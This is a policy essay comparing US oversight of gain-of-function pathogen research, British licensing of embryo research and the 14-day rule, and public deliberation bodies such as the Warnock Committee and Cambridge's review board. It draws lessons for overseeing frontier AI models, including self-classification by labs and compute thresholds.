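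Earlier accounts of the influenza centers project disagree with the official record. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) told Congress that the department had "reviewed and approved" all three projects it had seen by then. It described the third, the influenza centers project, as approved with extra safeguards, after which the scientists switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. In 2023 GAO also reported that the review group had found this project acceptable with more safeguards. According to ASPR, however, the group found the enhancement work "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed", and NIAID recommended removing it.

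These accounts agree that no one funded the enhancement work, but disagree on who stopped it. If ASPR is right, the reviewers turned down half of the enhancement work they saw. If the earlier accounts are right, the reviewers refused nothing until 2024, and either the funder or the scientists dropped the enhancement work in 2019. The department has not published its reasoning in either case, so outsiders can't tell which version is correct.

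The record shows some constraint. Two projects went ahead in a changed form after more than four years without money for their main experiments, and two pieces of enhancement work did not get NIH funding. The record doesn't show whether someone else later paid for that work.

### Few projects or few referrals

Only four reviews took place in seven years, perhaps because very little research met the definition or because the funder seldom referred its own projects.

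There is good evidence that few projects qualified. The definition requires a pathogen that is highly transmissible and highly dangerous in people, which excludes most work in virology. Stanley Perlman, a virologist at the University of Iowa, told ASBMB, a society of biochemists, that under the strictest definition "no GOF experiments have been performed". Even the bird flu experiments would not count by that standard, because the altered viruses spread among ferrets, not people.

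Scientists also had reason to avoid the review. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), researchers describe it as slow, opaque and restrictive, and say changing policies had discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. The Congressional Research Service found no public figures on how many scientists withdrew a project after NIH referred it.

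The evidence that the funder referred too few projects concerns how the referral system worked. The departmental group could review only the projects that agencies referred to it, and NIAID made every referral up to September 2022. The key phrase, "reasonably anticipated", was not defined. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Health department officials agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria clear, yet NIAID had written its own guidance on how to apply them. Under that guidance, staff were to refer doubtful cases, which counts against the idea that NIAID tried to hide its projects.

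### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-documented test of these two explanations is the dispute over NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, which researchers in Wuhan used to build hybrid coronaviruses. NIH did not send the project to the department for review, and critics think it should have.

NIH officials gave GAO two reasons. No one had shown that the bat viruses could infect people, so the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

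The first reason depends on the distinction between infecting human cells in the laboratory and infecting a person. In 2013 scientists had isolated a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells, which is a warning sign but doesn't prove that it can infect a person. Under the framework's definition, a virus could escape review because its danger was unknown, even if the experiment was meant to determine that danger.

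NIH's precautions make its second reason less convincing. When EcoHealth reported in the grant's second year that it had built the hybrid viruses, NIH staff flagged this as a risk. They required the researchers to stop if a hybrid grew faster than the original virus by more than a set amount. They chose growth as a warning sign because nobody had good data on how the viruses would behave. The staff evidently thought enhancement was possible enough to plan for, but did not consider it likely enough to trigger review.

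The condition also relied on the grantee to report problems. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. NIH later found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners and moved to end that part of the grant. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

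The case gives some support to both explanations. NIH could defend its decision under the definition as written, so a narrow rule accounts for part of the low number. But the decision was a close call, and NIH was again classifying its own grant. An independent reviewer might have reached the same conclusion, but critics would have had less reason to distrust it. None of this establishes where Covid-19 came from. The sources that GAO reviewed in 2026 identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research, though one of GAO's eight experts was convinced that the pandemic had.

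In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the Covid-19 virus. The university said it did not need NIH's clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself, while NIAID officials said they would have wanted to know about them beforehand. Gillum and Vogel (2022) cite the study as evidence that the scope of the rules was uncertain.

### Secret reviewers

GAO found in 2023 that the health department did not publish who sat on its review group, their qualifications, or how they applied the criteria, so even GAO could not assess whether the group had enough expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that scientists' proposals contained confidential ideas. These are serious concerns, but the department could have listed members' fields without naming them, and GAO recommended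 sharing this kind of information.

GAO also asked the department to define "reasonably anticipated". The department took no position on either recommendation and had carried out neither by December 2025.

In January 2026, GAO reported that agencies were giving the White House information about risky research that they did not give the public. A December 2024 report, for example, described the risks reviewers had found in particular projects and the measures to reduce them. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the most closely watched pathogens and toxins, but the public could not see how many NIH had changed or rejected because of the risk. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) favored releasing general figures.

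The government knows even less about private research. White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhancement work is privately funded. Private laboratories have to register with the federal program for dangerous pathogens only if they handle something on its list.

### The July 2026 policy

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy to tighten the system by covering more pathogens and giving institutions a larger role in review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the executive order issued the day before required officials to revise or replace it.

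The replacement came out in July 2026. The 2017 framework let the department fund an enhancement experiment if the benefits justified the risks, whereas the US government's new policy prohibits federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" altogether. Research falls under the ban if it could cause serious harm to society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

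1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules;
2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or transmissible, or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
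7. recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes but may not meet the full definition. The government can fund this research after review.

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants federal money to test a new antiviral drug against bird flu from dairy cattle. As part of the test, she will grow the virus with the drug to see whether resistance develops. Drug developers do this routinely, but resistance is on the list. Before she applies, she has to decide whether her project fits either category and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her university must also certify that the application is accurate.

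If a researcher decides that her project might fall under the federal policy on gain-of-function research, she takes it to her university's institutional review entity. This panel needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages universities to add people from the local community but doesn't require it, so all five members could be her colleagues. She and the panel write a first analysis of risks and benefits, which goes to the funding agency with her application.

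If the agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the review panel prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must show how the researcher will avoid a prohibited result, for example by using a weakened strain, rather than how to produce that result safely.

The agency sends these documents to a single federal review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". For emergencies and urgent national security work, the target is 30 days. The agency still makes the decision, as it did under the 2017 framework. But the new body serves the whole government, must provide its members' names, and must report publicly on its recommendations each year. The policy does not specify whether the names will be public.

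Once the work begins, the university panel reviews the plan at least once a year. If the virologist's experiment unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited research, she must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report such a result, she or the university could lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Grant recipients must also agree that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them. This agreement makes it easier to sue over a false attestation under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

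A researcher who attests that her project fits neither category avoids the panel's analysis and the federal review, and faces only the agency's check and a possible audit.

A university that takes federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous research in its privately funded projects and report it every year to its main funding agency. But federal policy does not prohibit that research. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all such work in the United States, and it has left the options to a working group.

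The policy also exempts research done purely on computers, unless it involves institutions or people the government considers a security concern. Scientists may use federal money to build software that designs new forms of pathogens, and to produce the designs. The rules apply once a proposal includes making one of those pathogens in the laboratory. A detailed design for a more transmissible virus could meet the policy's own definition of serious harm, which includes dangerous information, though there is a case for treating designs differently because they cannot escape from a laboratory or infect its workers. The White House plans to have an interagency group monitor research that combines biology and AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but monitoring alone would not give the group the power to stop a project.

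The government was supposed to set up the federal review body within 90 days, by mid-October. In early December 2026, ASPR's page on the new reviews listed no members or completed reviews. ASPR announced there only that a federally funded research center, a private organization that works for the government under long-term contracts, would run the body, and that details would follow. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold until both the body and the agencies' guidance, due in mid-November, are in place.

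### Critics on both sides

Many scientists who work on infectious disease think the policy covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

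Some early signs support them. Huxiu reports that the 2025 suspensions, which used similar language, covered antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. It also reports that scientists disagree about whether it is too early to ban mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet.

People who wanted tougher rules objected to the delay. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed draft policies as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) in September 2025 that the government's failure to deliver the policies on time was "very disappointing". The final version gave these critics an explicit ban, the first of its kind according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But the policy does not stop privately funded work, and it still relies on researchers to identify their own dangerous projects.

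Lipsitch supports strict controls but still doubts the policy's wording, so his assessment is harder to dismiss as self-interest. He told Reardon that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. The main text bans research that meets the definition, but a footnote adds an instruction to weigh the benefits for new medicines against the possible harm. One official could therefore use the footnote to approve valuable experiments that another, reading the ban as absolute, would reject. Universities might then report almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how cautious they are.

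### The odds of catching a wrong answer

The new federal body may audit no more than a quarter of negative attestations each year, so a project that a researcher has wrongly cleared has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited. The chance could be zero, because the policy allows audits but doesn't require them.

Suppose researchers submit 1,000 negative attestations in a year and eight of them are wrong. If the body audits the full quarter, it will examine two of the eight on average, and there is about a 10 percent chance that it will examine none of them. If auditors recognize half of the errors they see, they will catch one of the eight on average.

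Funding agencies are another check because they must look at every attestation for proposals they might fund. If an agency caught half the errors, four would remain, and the audit would examine one of those on average. The real result would probably be worse, because the agency may want to fund the work, and because the agency and the auditor would both read the same researcher's description of the project and could overlook the same thing.

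The penalties should deter people from lying. A one-in-four chance of losing five years of eligibility equals an average loss of 15 months, a large risk for a scientist who depends on federal grants. The penalties do much less to prevent honest mistakes. A researcher who says her project needs federal review faces extra paperwork, a wait of about three months and perhaps a refusal, so when in doubt she has a reason to say it doesn't, but a university lawyer worried about penalties has a reason to make her say it does. If the lawyers prevail, the federal body could receive hundreds of harmless projects and have less time for the dangerous ones.

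### AI labs that classify their own models

AI labs rely on self-identification too, since each lab decides which safety level applies to its own model. A lab has better evidence than a virologist because it can test a finished model, while a virologist has to predict the result of an experiment. But the lab also chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and interprets the scores. A finding of danger may delay a product worth billions of dollars, so a lab is more tempted than a grant-funded scientist to resolve doubts in its own favor.

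Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 resemble NIAID's instruction to refer doubtful cases. Treating uncertain cases as dangerous is sensible, but a lab that adopts this rule voluntarily can also abandon it, and outsiders may not be able to tell how consistently the lab follows it.

The 2017 framework suggests that outside reviewers of AI models should not have to wait for labs to refer them. If reviewers saw only the models that labs had already declared dangerous, they would miss the most important mistakes, which are dangerous models that labs judged safe. The public would also learn very little from a short list of referrals. Reviewers would need the power to review any model and to see the test results behind each finding that a model was safe.

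It would also help to base the decision to review a model on facts an outsider can check, such as how much computing power a lab used to train it. Computing power has the same weakness as a list of pathogens, because a small model could be dangerous and a large one harmless. But it would only determine which models get reviewed, and someone other than the developer would then make the harder judgment about danger.

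Auditing should be easier for frontier models than for biology. A federal body that faces thousands of grant applications has to take a sample, but only a handful of companies release frontier models, so reviewers could check every negative finding before release. Models that a lab uses only internally are harder to audit because reviewers may not know they exist, as with unregistered private laboratories, and a higher audit rate would not reach those models.

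## Licensing embryo research by statute

American review of dangerous pathogen research has little authority over privately funded laboratories, but British law on embryo research applies to everyone, because the main prohibition in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* begins "No person shall". According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's article *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*, no other country had a comprehensive national policy on the use of human embryos at the time.

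### What needs a license

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) tells applicants that they need its license for research on embryos, but not for research on eggs or sperm alone. No license can permit certain activities, such as placing a human embryo in an animal or keeping one after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a groove that forms at about two weeks, when the embryo's single layer of cells begins to turn into the three layers that produce all the organs.

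The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from an independent British ethics body, sets out the main tests for a license. The project must serve at least one of eight purposes, which include treating infertility, understanding miscarriage and developing contraception. This test excludes little serious science, because the eighth purpose, "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos", is broad enough to cover most basic embryology. Researchers also need clear endpoints for their experiments, and records that would let an auditor confirm that no embryo passed the legal limit. To create embryos instead of using ones left over from fertility treatment, they must show an exceptional need.

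In early 2016, HFEA's license committee allowed a team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in donated embryos. Nobody outside China had done this before, according to HFEA's 2022 discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments*. The law already prohibited transferring research embryos to a woman, so the committee could decide on the experiment without settling whether anyone should ever make edited babies.

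HFEA can enforce these rules partly because it also licenses and inspects the fertility clinics that supply nearly all the embryos. Donors must consent to a named project, which creates a paper trail from the clinic to the laboratory. HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, described the system in 2024 as one where "every embryo counts and, in turn, must be accounted for" (Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*). A secret laboratory would need a clinic willing to risk its own license to supply it.

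### Eighteen projects and a shortage of embryos

In November 2025, 18 projects had licenses to use live human embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions no refusals or revocations in its account of the system, and there seems to be no public tally of either. The HFEA routinely advises applicants before they apply, which would keep refusals low in any case.

The supply of embryos gives a better idea of what holds researchers back. British patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019, a fall of 96 percent. One busy laboratory can use about 300 a year, so the 2019 donations would have supplied roughly two. Part of the decline was probably due to lower demand, because scientists were switching to stem cells.

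But the consent rule also makes donation difficult. A patient can donate only to a named project, so a clinic without a research partner has no project to offer its patients, and only 12 of the UK's 107 fertility clinics recruit donors. When HFEA surveyed 188 patients in 2017, 58 percent would rather have donated their spare embryos than discarded them. This administrative requirement may well constrain British embryo research more than the license committee does. Even so, the number of published studies has risen while donations have fallen, and the council has found no clear explanation.

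HFEA has some protection against capture. Nine of the 14 members at its January 2025 meeting were lay people, according to HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025). But HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes a growing reliance on fee income, which ties its budget to the activity of the clinics it regulates. The 2022 discussion paper also raised the idea of giving HFEA a legal duty to support innovation, which would give it a reason to favor approval. Even a captured HFEA could not extend the limit on how long an embryo may live in the laboratory, because Parliament has kept that decision, the most disputed one, for itself.

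### Why day 14

A US government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended one in 1984. A companion briefing on ethics, published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 2025, gives the committee's two biological reasons. An embryo at this stage cannot feel pain, and up to about day 14 it can still split into twins, so it is not yet a definite individual.

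The Warnock committee chose a 14-day limit to allow some research while giving the public a stopping point that the law could enforce. It did not believe that an embryo gains moral status on day 14. Warnock later explained the advantage of a number: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026)). An inspector can therefore check a date instead of arguing about what a microscope shows. Under the Act, the limit is 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, and time spent frozen doesn't count.

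When Parliament adopted the 14-day limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days, so scientists gave up nothing they were able to do. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, calls the limit "a truly academic issue" for most of its history. The scientists who joined the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments had also given up little, but their promise lasted only seven months, while the 14-day limit went a quarter of a century without a serious test.

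### When embryos reached the limit

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, ending the experiments before the 14-day limit. The embryos grew without maternal tissue and did not develop normally in every respect, but the results made it plausible that laboratories could sustain embryos past day 14. In a June 2026 policy paper, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that researchers now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, not because the technology fails.

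That is probably true of some experiments, but the council's own literature review found no study that had grown human embryos past day 14, even in countries where the law might allow it. Technical difficulty, cautious funders and professional norms may all help explain this. Scientists have kept monkey embryos alive for about 27 days, so the technical barrier may not last long. However, human embryos implant differently, and the same methods might not work for them.

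Professional rules were the first to change. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow voluntarily, had prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In 2021 it dropped the prohibition without setting a new limit and proposed that specialist committees consider such projects case by case, in places where the law permits them and the public broadly supports them.

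The HFEA's board decided in November 2024 to recommend a new British limit of 28 days. Thompson explained that anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to convince a license committee that the extra days were necessary, and stop as soon as the research allowed. The Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended the same limit in 2023.

On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics went slightly further and recommended a maximum of 30 days. Each project would have its own limit of 30 days or less, which HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a license condition. Both proposals combine a non-negotiable maximum with case-by-case review below it.

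Neither body can change the law. The HFEA first published proposals for reforming the Act in November 2023, and it acknowledges in its annual report that reform "was not progressed" in the year to March 2026. The limit is still 14 days, ten years after the culture results.

### Keeping the limit or moving it

Supporters of a longer limit want to study what they call the "black box" of human development. After day 14 researchers must destroy the embryos they grow, and tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available only from about day 28. Between those days, the embryo lays down its body plan and begins to form organs. Research on this period might help explain miscarriage, heart defects and spina bifida. Greely would allow research during the first four or five weeks, because other sources of tissue are scarce then. The HFEA adds that if the law already lets scientists use and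 destroy an embryo, they should learn as much as possible from it.

Some opponents believe an embryo has full moral status from conception, so they reject any research that destroys one. Others accept the current limit but think it is too early to extend it. Scientists have had only a decade to study the second week of development, and an embryo in a dish may differ from one in the womb in ways that make later results misleading.

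The fear of a slippery slope is older than the Act. The argument is that if Parliament moves the limit once because scientists find it inconvenient, it will be harder to refuse the next request. Defenders of an extension reply that the rule was meant to make society stop and look at new evidence before deciding whether to go on, so a legislature that openly reconsiders the limit is doing its job.

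Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she argues that it had little effect while nobody could reach the limit, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could. She adds that the public hears about the benefits from those who stand to gain most directly, and that earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. In the same collection, Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Crick, welcomed the 30-day proposal because so much about this period remains unknown.

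The committee's original concern about pain would still permit a limit of 28 or 30 days, because an embryo of that age has no working nervous system. Its other concern was that a definite individual exists after day 14, and nothing scientists have learned since 2016 weakens that. The proposed limits are based on what researchers want to observe rather than on either concern. Other tissue becomes available at roughly day 28, and a 30-day limit would give researchers more scope to study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

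That supports Smajdor's suspicion, and it suggests that a 30-day limit would come under the same pressure once embryos survived that long. The current limit has still been useful, even if Parliament eventually agrees to extend it. For ten years it has kept British scientists from growing embryos for longer, which might have been possible, while a regulator, an ethics council and members of the public debated the change openly.

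### Withholding money instead

The United States restricts embryo research through its federal budget. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the health department's annual funding law. The amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research, and for research that destroys them or exposes them to more than a small risk. No general federal law forbids the same work with private money, so states largely decide whether to allow it. South Dakota bans research that destroys embryos, while California has funded stem cell research, including work with embryonic cells.

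The amendment shifted research to private funding more than it stopped it. In 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin used private funds to grow the first stem cells from human embryos. NIH later paid for research on such cells, reasoning that the amendment protects embryos but not cells that others have already taken from them.

The government also lost influence by withholding money. NIH can attach conditions to work it funds, as it did with recombinant DNA, but not to work it is barred from funding. The Rockefeller team stopped before day 14 in 2016, although no federal law required it. A clear professional norm can restrain privately funded scientists too, at least while their colleagues and journals respect it.

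### Embryo models

Scientists grow stem cell-based embryo models from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to imitate part or all of an early embryo. Some models closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, after the legal limit, but generally lack the region where the brain develops and the tissues needed for implantation. Others include some of those supporting tissues and show the beginnings of organs. Scientists can therefore use models to study part of the period in which the law bars research on embryos.

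The Act does not clearly cover these embryo models. It defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which is circular, and includes an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo" (*Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*). Thompson called the definition "vague and now arguably inadequate". There would be a strong case for calling a model an embryo if it could develop into a baby, but the only conclusive test would be to transfer it to a woman, which would be unethical.

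The statute covers only live embryos, which leaves a smaller gap. Bristows, a law firm, describes a study in England of an embryo that was 16 to 19 days old. The research was lawful because the embryo was no longer alive and so fell under a different statute, on human tissue.

In 2008 Parliament had tried to prepare for new technology. It spent a good deal of time on embryos that combine human and animal material, which according to Thompson turned out to be a scientific dead end. More usefully, it gave ministers the power to expand the definition of an embryo by regulation, without another Act.

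Ministers could use that power to cover embryo models, but the models would then fall under rules designed for embryos, including the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that a similar reading of Australian law has effectively halted research on these models there. The council prefers to amend the Act to make clear that models are not embryos, ban implanting one in a person or animal for reproduction, and test lighter rules under supervision. It also proposed barring models that could feel pain or have awareness, in an article for the Progress Educational Trust. The trust, a charity, helped write a voluntary British code for this research in 2024, which for now is the main British safeguard specific to these models.

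Whether embryo models defeat the purpose of the 14-day limit depends on what the limit is for. If it protects something with the potential to become a person, a model without that potential is a welcome substitute, much as synthetic genes let Genentech make insulin without the risk of hidden viruses. If people also object to experiments on something that looks and develops like a human, or that might one day feel pain, models raise the same concern without a regulator to oversee them. Models are also unlikely to replace embryos completely, because scientists have to check them against real embryos. A model of a day-21 embryo is hard to trust when nobody is allowed to grow an embryo to day 21 for comparison, so better models could strengthen the case for extending the limit.

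### He Jiankui's forged approval

He Jiankui bypassed review by concealing his work, which led to the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. In January 2019, investigators in Guangdong province concluded that the certificate he had produced before the birth, which showed approval from a hospital ethics committee in Shenzhen, was forged. They also concluded that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. The fathers had HIV, which barred them from fertility treatment in China, so he had other people take their blood tests. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him, and convicted two colleagues. China has since made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

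A forged ethics certificate works when the institution receiving it doesn't check with the committee that supposedly issued it. The private review board in GAO's undercover investigation made a similar mistake when it accepted a false statement about FDA clearance. British law would have made He Jiankui's plan harder to carry out, because HFEA issues its licenses itself and no license can authorize a pregnancy using an embryo with edited nuclear genes.

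In Britain, a determined doctor with a loyal embryologist might still be able to do what He Jiankui did. The HFEA inspects licensed clinics only every two years, and records are accurate only if staff fill them in honestly. But the staff would know they were risking up to ten years in prison, a clearer threat than He's colleagues faced. An AI reviewer also has to rely on a lab's honesty when the lab submits its own summary of outside safety tests, so the reviewer should get the results directly from the testers.

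### Day 14 and compute thresholds

Several AI laws apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law. A compute threshold has the advantages Warnock saw in a 14-day limit. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and an auditor can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long. The threshold also applies regardless of who funds the work, as British embryo law does and as proposals to license frontier models would.

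The 14-day limit corresponds to a fixed stage of development, since a normal embryo at day 14 is at the same stage in 2026 as it was in 1990. A compute threshold is a less stable measure of what an AI model can do, because the capability gained from a given amount of compute changes as engineers find better algorithms and data.

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, well below California's threshold. In three years it would take about 7.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the European threshold too.

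New techniques can also get around the definition of training. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, or let a model use more computing time on each question after training. Either method can produce a more capable system with little additional training compute. Embryo models created a similar problem for the 1990 Act. In both cases, the number in the statute stays the same, but another technique leads to much the same result. Legislators can close some of these gaps. California's law, for example, already counts later rounds of training as well as the first.

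A compute threshold is therefore a proxy that becomes less accurate as engineering improves, and it is more like the Act's definition of an embryo than its 14-day limit. It can still be useful, because a mistake in a trigger does less harm than a mistake in a prohibition. Growing an embryo past the limit is a serious crime, while a developer that crosses a compute threshold generally has to publish plans, run tests or report incidents. A rough number is good enough for that if someone keeps it up to date and has another way to identify dangerous models below it.

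Britain's experience with updating its embryo law is discouraging. The rules on preventing inherited mitochondrial disease name two permitted techniques, so doctors could not use a third even if it worked better. In 2022, HFEA proposed that Parliament write principles into the Act and leave the choice of techniques to the regulator, but Parliament has not done so. A compute threshold set when HFEA published its formal proposals for reform three years ago would now be 27 times too high under the assumption above.

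Letting a regulator change the threshold would remove the delay, but companies would have good reason to lobby for a higher one once it began to cover their models. Scientists likewise asked to extend the 14-day limit once embryos could survive that long. The 1990 Act partly addresses this problem by letting ministers use their special power to add to the definition of an embryo but not to remove anything from it. Extending the 14-day limit takes a new Act. An AI law could similarly let a regulator lower the threshold or add other triggers quickly, while only the legislature could raise it.

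As computing power gets cheaper, a threshold that can only fall would cover more and more ordinary models, leaving reviewers less time for the dangerous ones. The regulator would need a way to exempt a particular model after examining it and publishing its reasons, so that the workload could shrink without letting unexamined models through.

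## Public deliberation

Some people who want the public to have a say over frontier AI cite as a model the committee that recommended the 14-day limit on embryo research. Only one of its sixteen members was a developmental biologist, but Parliament enacted the limit.

The public can have a say in several ways. In a consultation, officials collect opinions and then decide for themselves. In a deliberation, people with no professional stake hear evidence, question experts and recommend a course of action. The public rarely makes the decision itself. Even thorough consultation or deliberation may change nothing in a laboratory unless someone with power acts on the result.

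### The Warnock Committee

The British government set up the Warnock Committee in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF). Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists six doctors, three lawyers, two social workers and a theologian among the committee's members, with the philosopher Mary Warnock as chair. The government chose the members rather than convening a panel of ordinary citizens, and the committee learned the public's views through consultation.

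According to *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015), nearly 300 organizations and specialists gave evidence to the committee, and members of the public sent it 695 letters and submissions. The committee regretted that it had not heard from a wider range of minority groups. It is hard to check how the committee weighed the evidence, because the government never published it and the House of Commons Library has mislaid most of its copies.

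The committee did some of its most useful work by changing the question. Many witnesses asked when life begins, or whether an embryo is a person. Warnock (1985) argued in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that these look like questions of fact but are really questions of value. Everyone agreed that an embryo is alive and human, but that did not settle how society ought to treat it, so the members took up that question, considering both the harm research does to the embryo and the benefits to other people. They wrote that their feelings changed as they examined the evidence. An opinion poll gives people no chance to examine evidence in this way.

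The members of the Warnock committee still disagreed at the end. Three opposed all experiments on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so only nine of the sixteen supported the recommendation to allow it. Two members also dissented on surrogacy because they wanted licensed nonprofit agencies to be able to arrange it. Warnock thought that a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative. She also rejected a proposal by Peter Singer and Deane Wells to fill such committees with experts in ethics, arguing that nobody gives up beliefs about birth and family on an expert's word.

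The committee had no power to bind anyone. In Warnock's words, "we did not dictate, we advised". Parliament was hostile at first, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have stopped research on embryos. The bill never became law, and opinion in Parliament shifted over the next five years. Hammond-Browning, drawing on work by Michael Mulkay, attributes the change to scientists presenting a united front while their religious opponents became divided. The 1990 Act closely followed the committee's recommendations. Parliament acted faster where there was more agreement, banning commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985.

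During those six years, embryo researchers worked under a voluntary licensing body that the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional college had set up. Warnock later mentioned the six years when arguing that the public needs time to understand new embryo research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule*. The wait did little harm, since nobody could yet keep an embryo alive close to day 14. The process probably allowed more research than it prevented, because scientists might have failed to stop a bill like Powell's without a respected compromise to defend.

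### The Cambridge review board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a more direct role. In June 1976 they learned that Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second-highest containment level. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called public hearings. On July 7 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The city later extended the halt by three months.

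The council also asked for a review board. When the city manager, James Sullivan, announced its members, he explained why he had rejected two other designs (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a board of scientists because they were already divided over the hazards and few knowledgeable ones would come without fixed views. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialized in infectious disease. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the city's health commissioner, the original chair, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

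The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, compares the board to a jury that heard arguments from both sides.

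In December 1976 the board's members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. They wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. On February 7, 1977, the council adopted most of the recommendations 9 to 0, with Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voting in favor.

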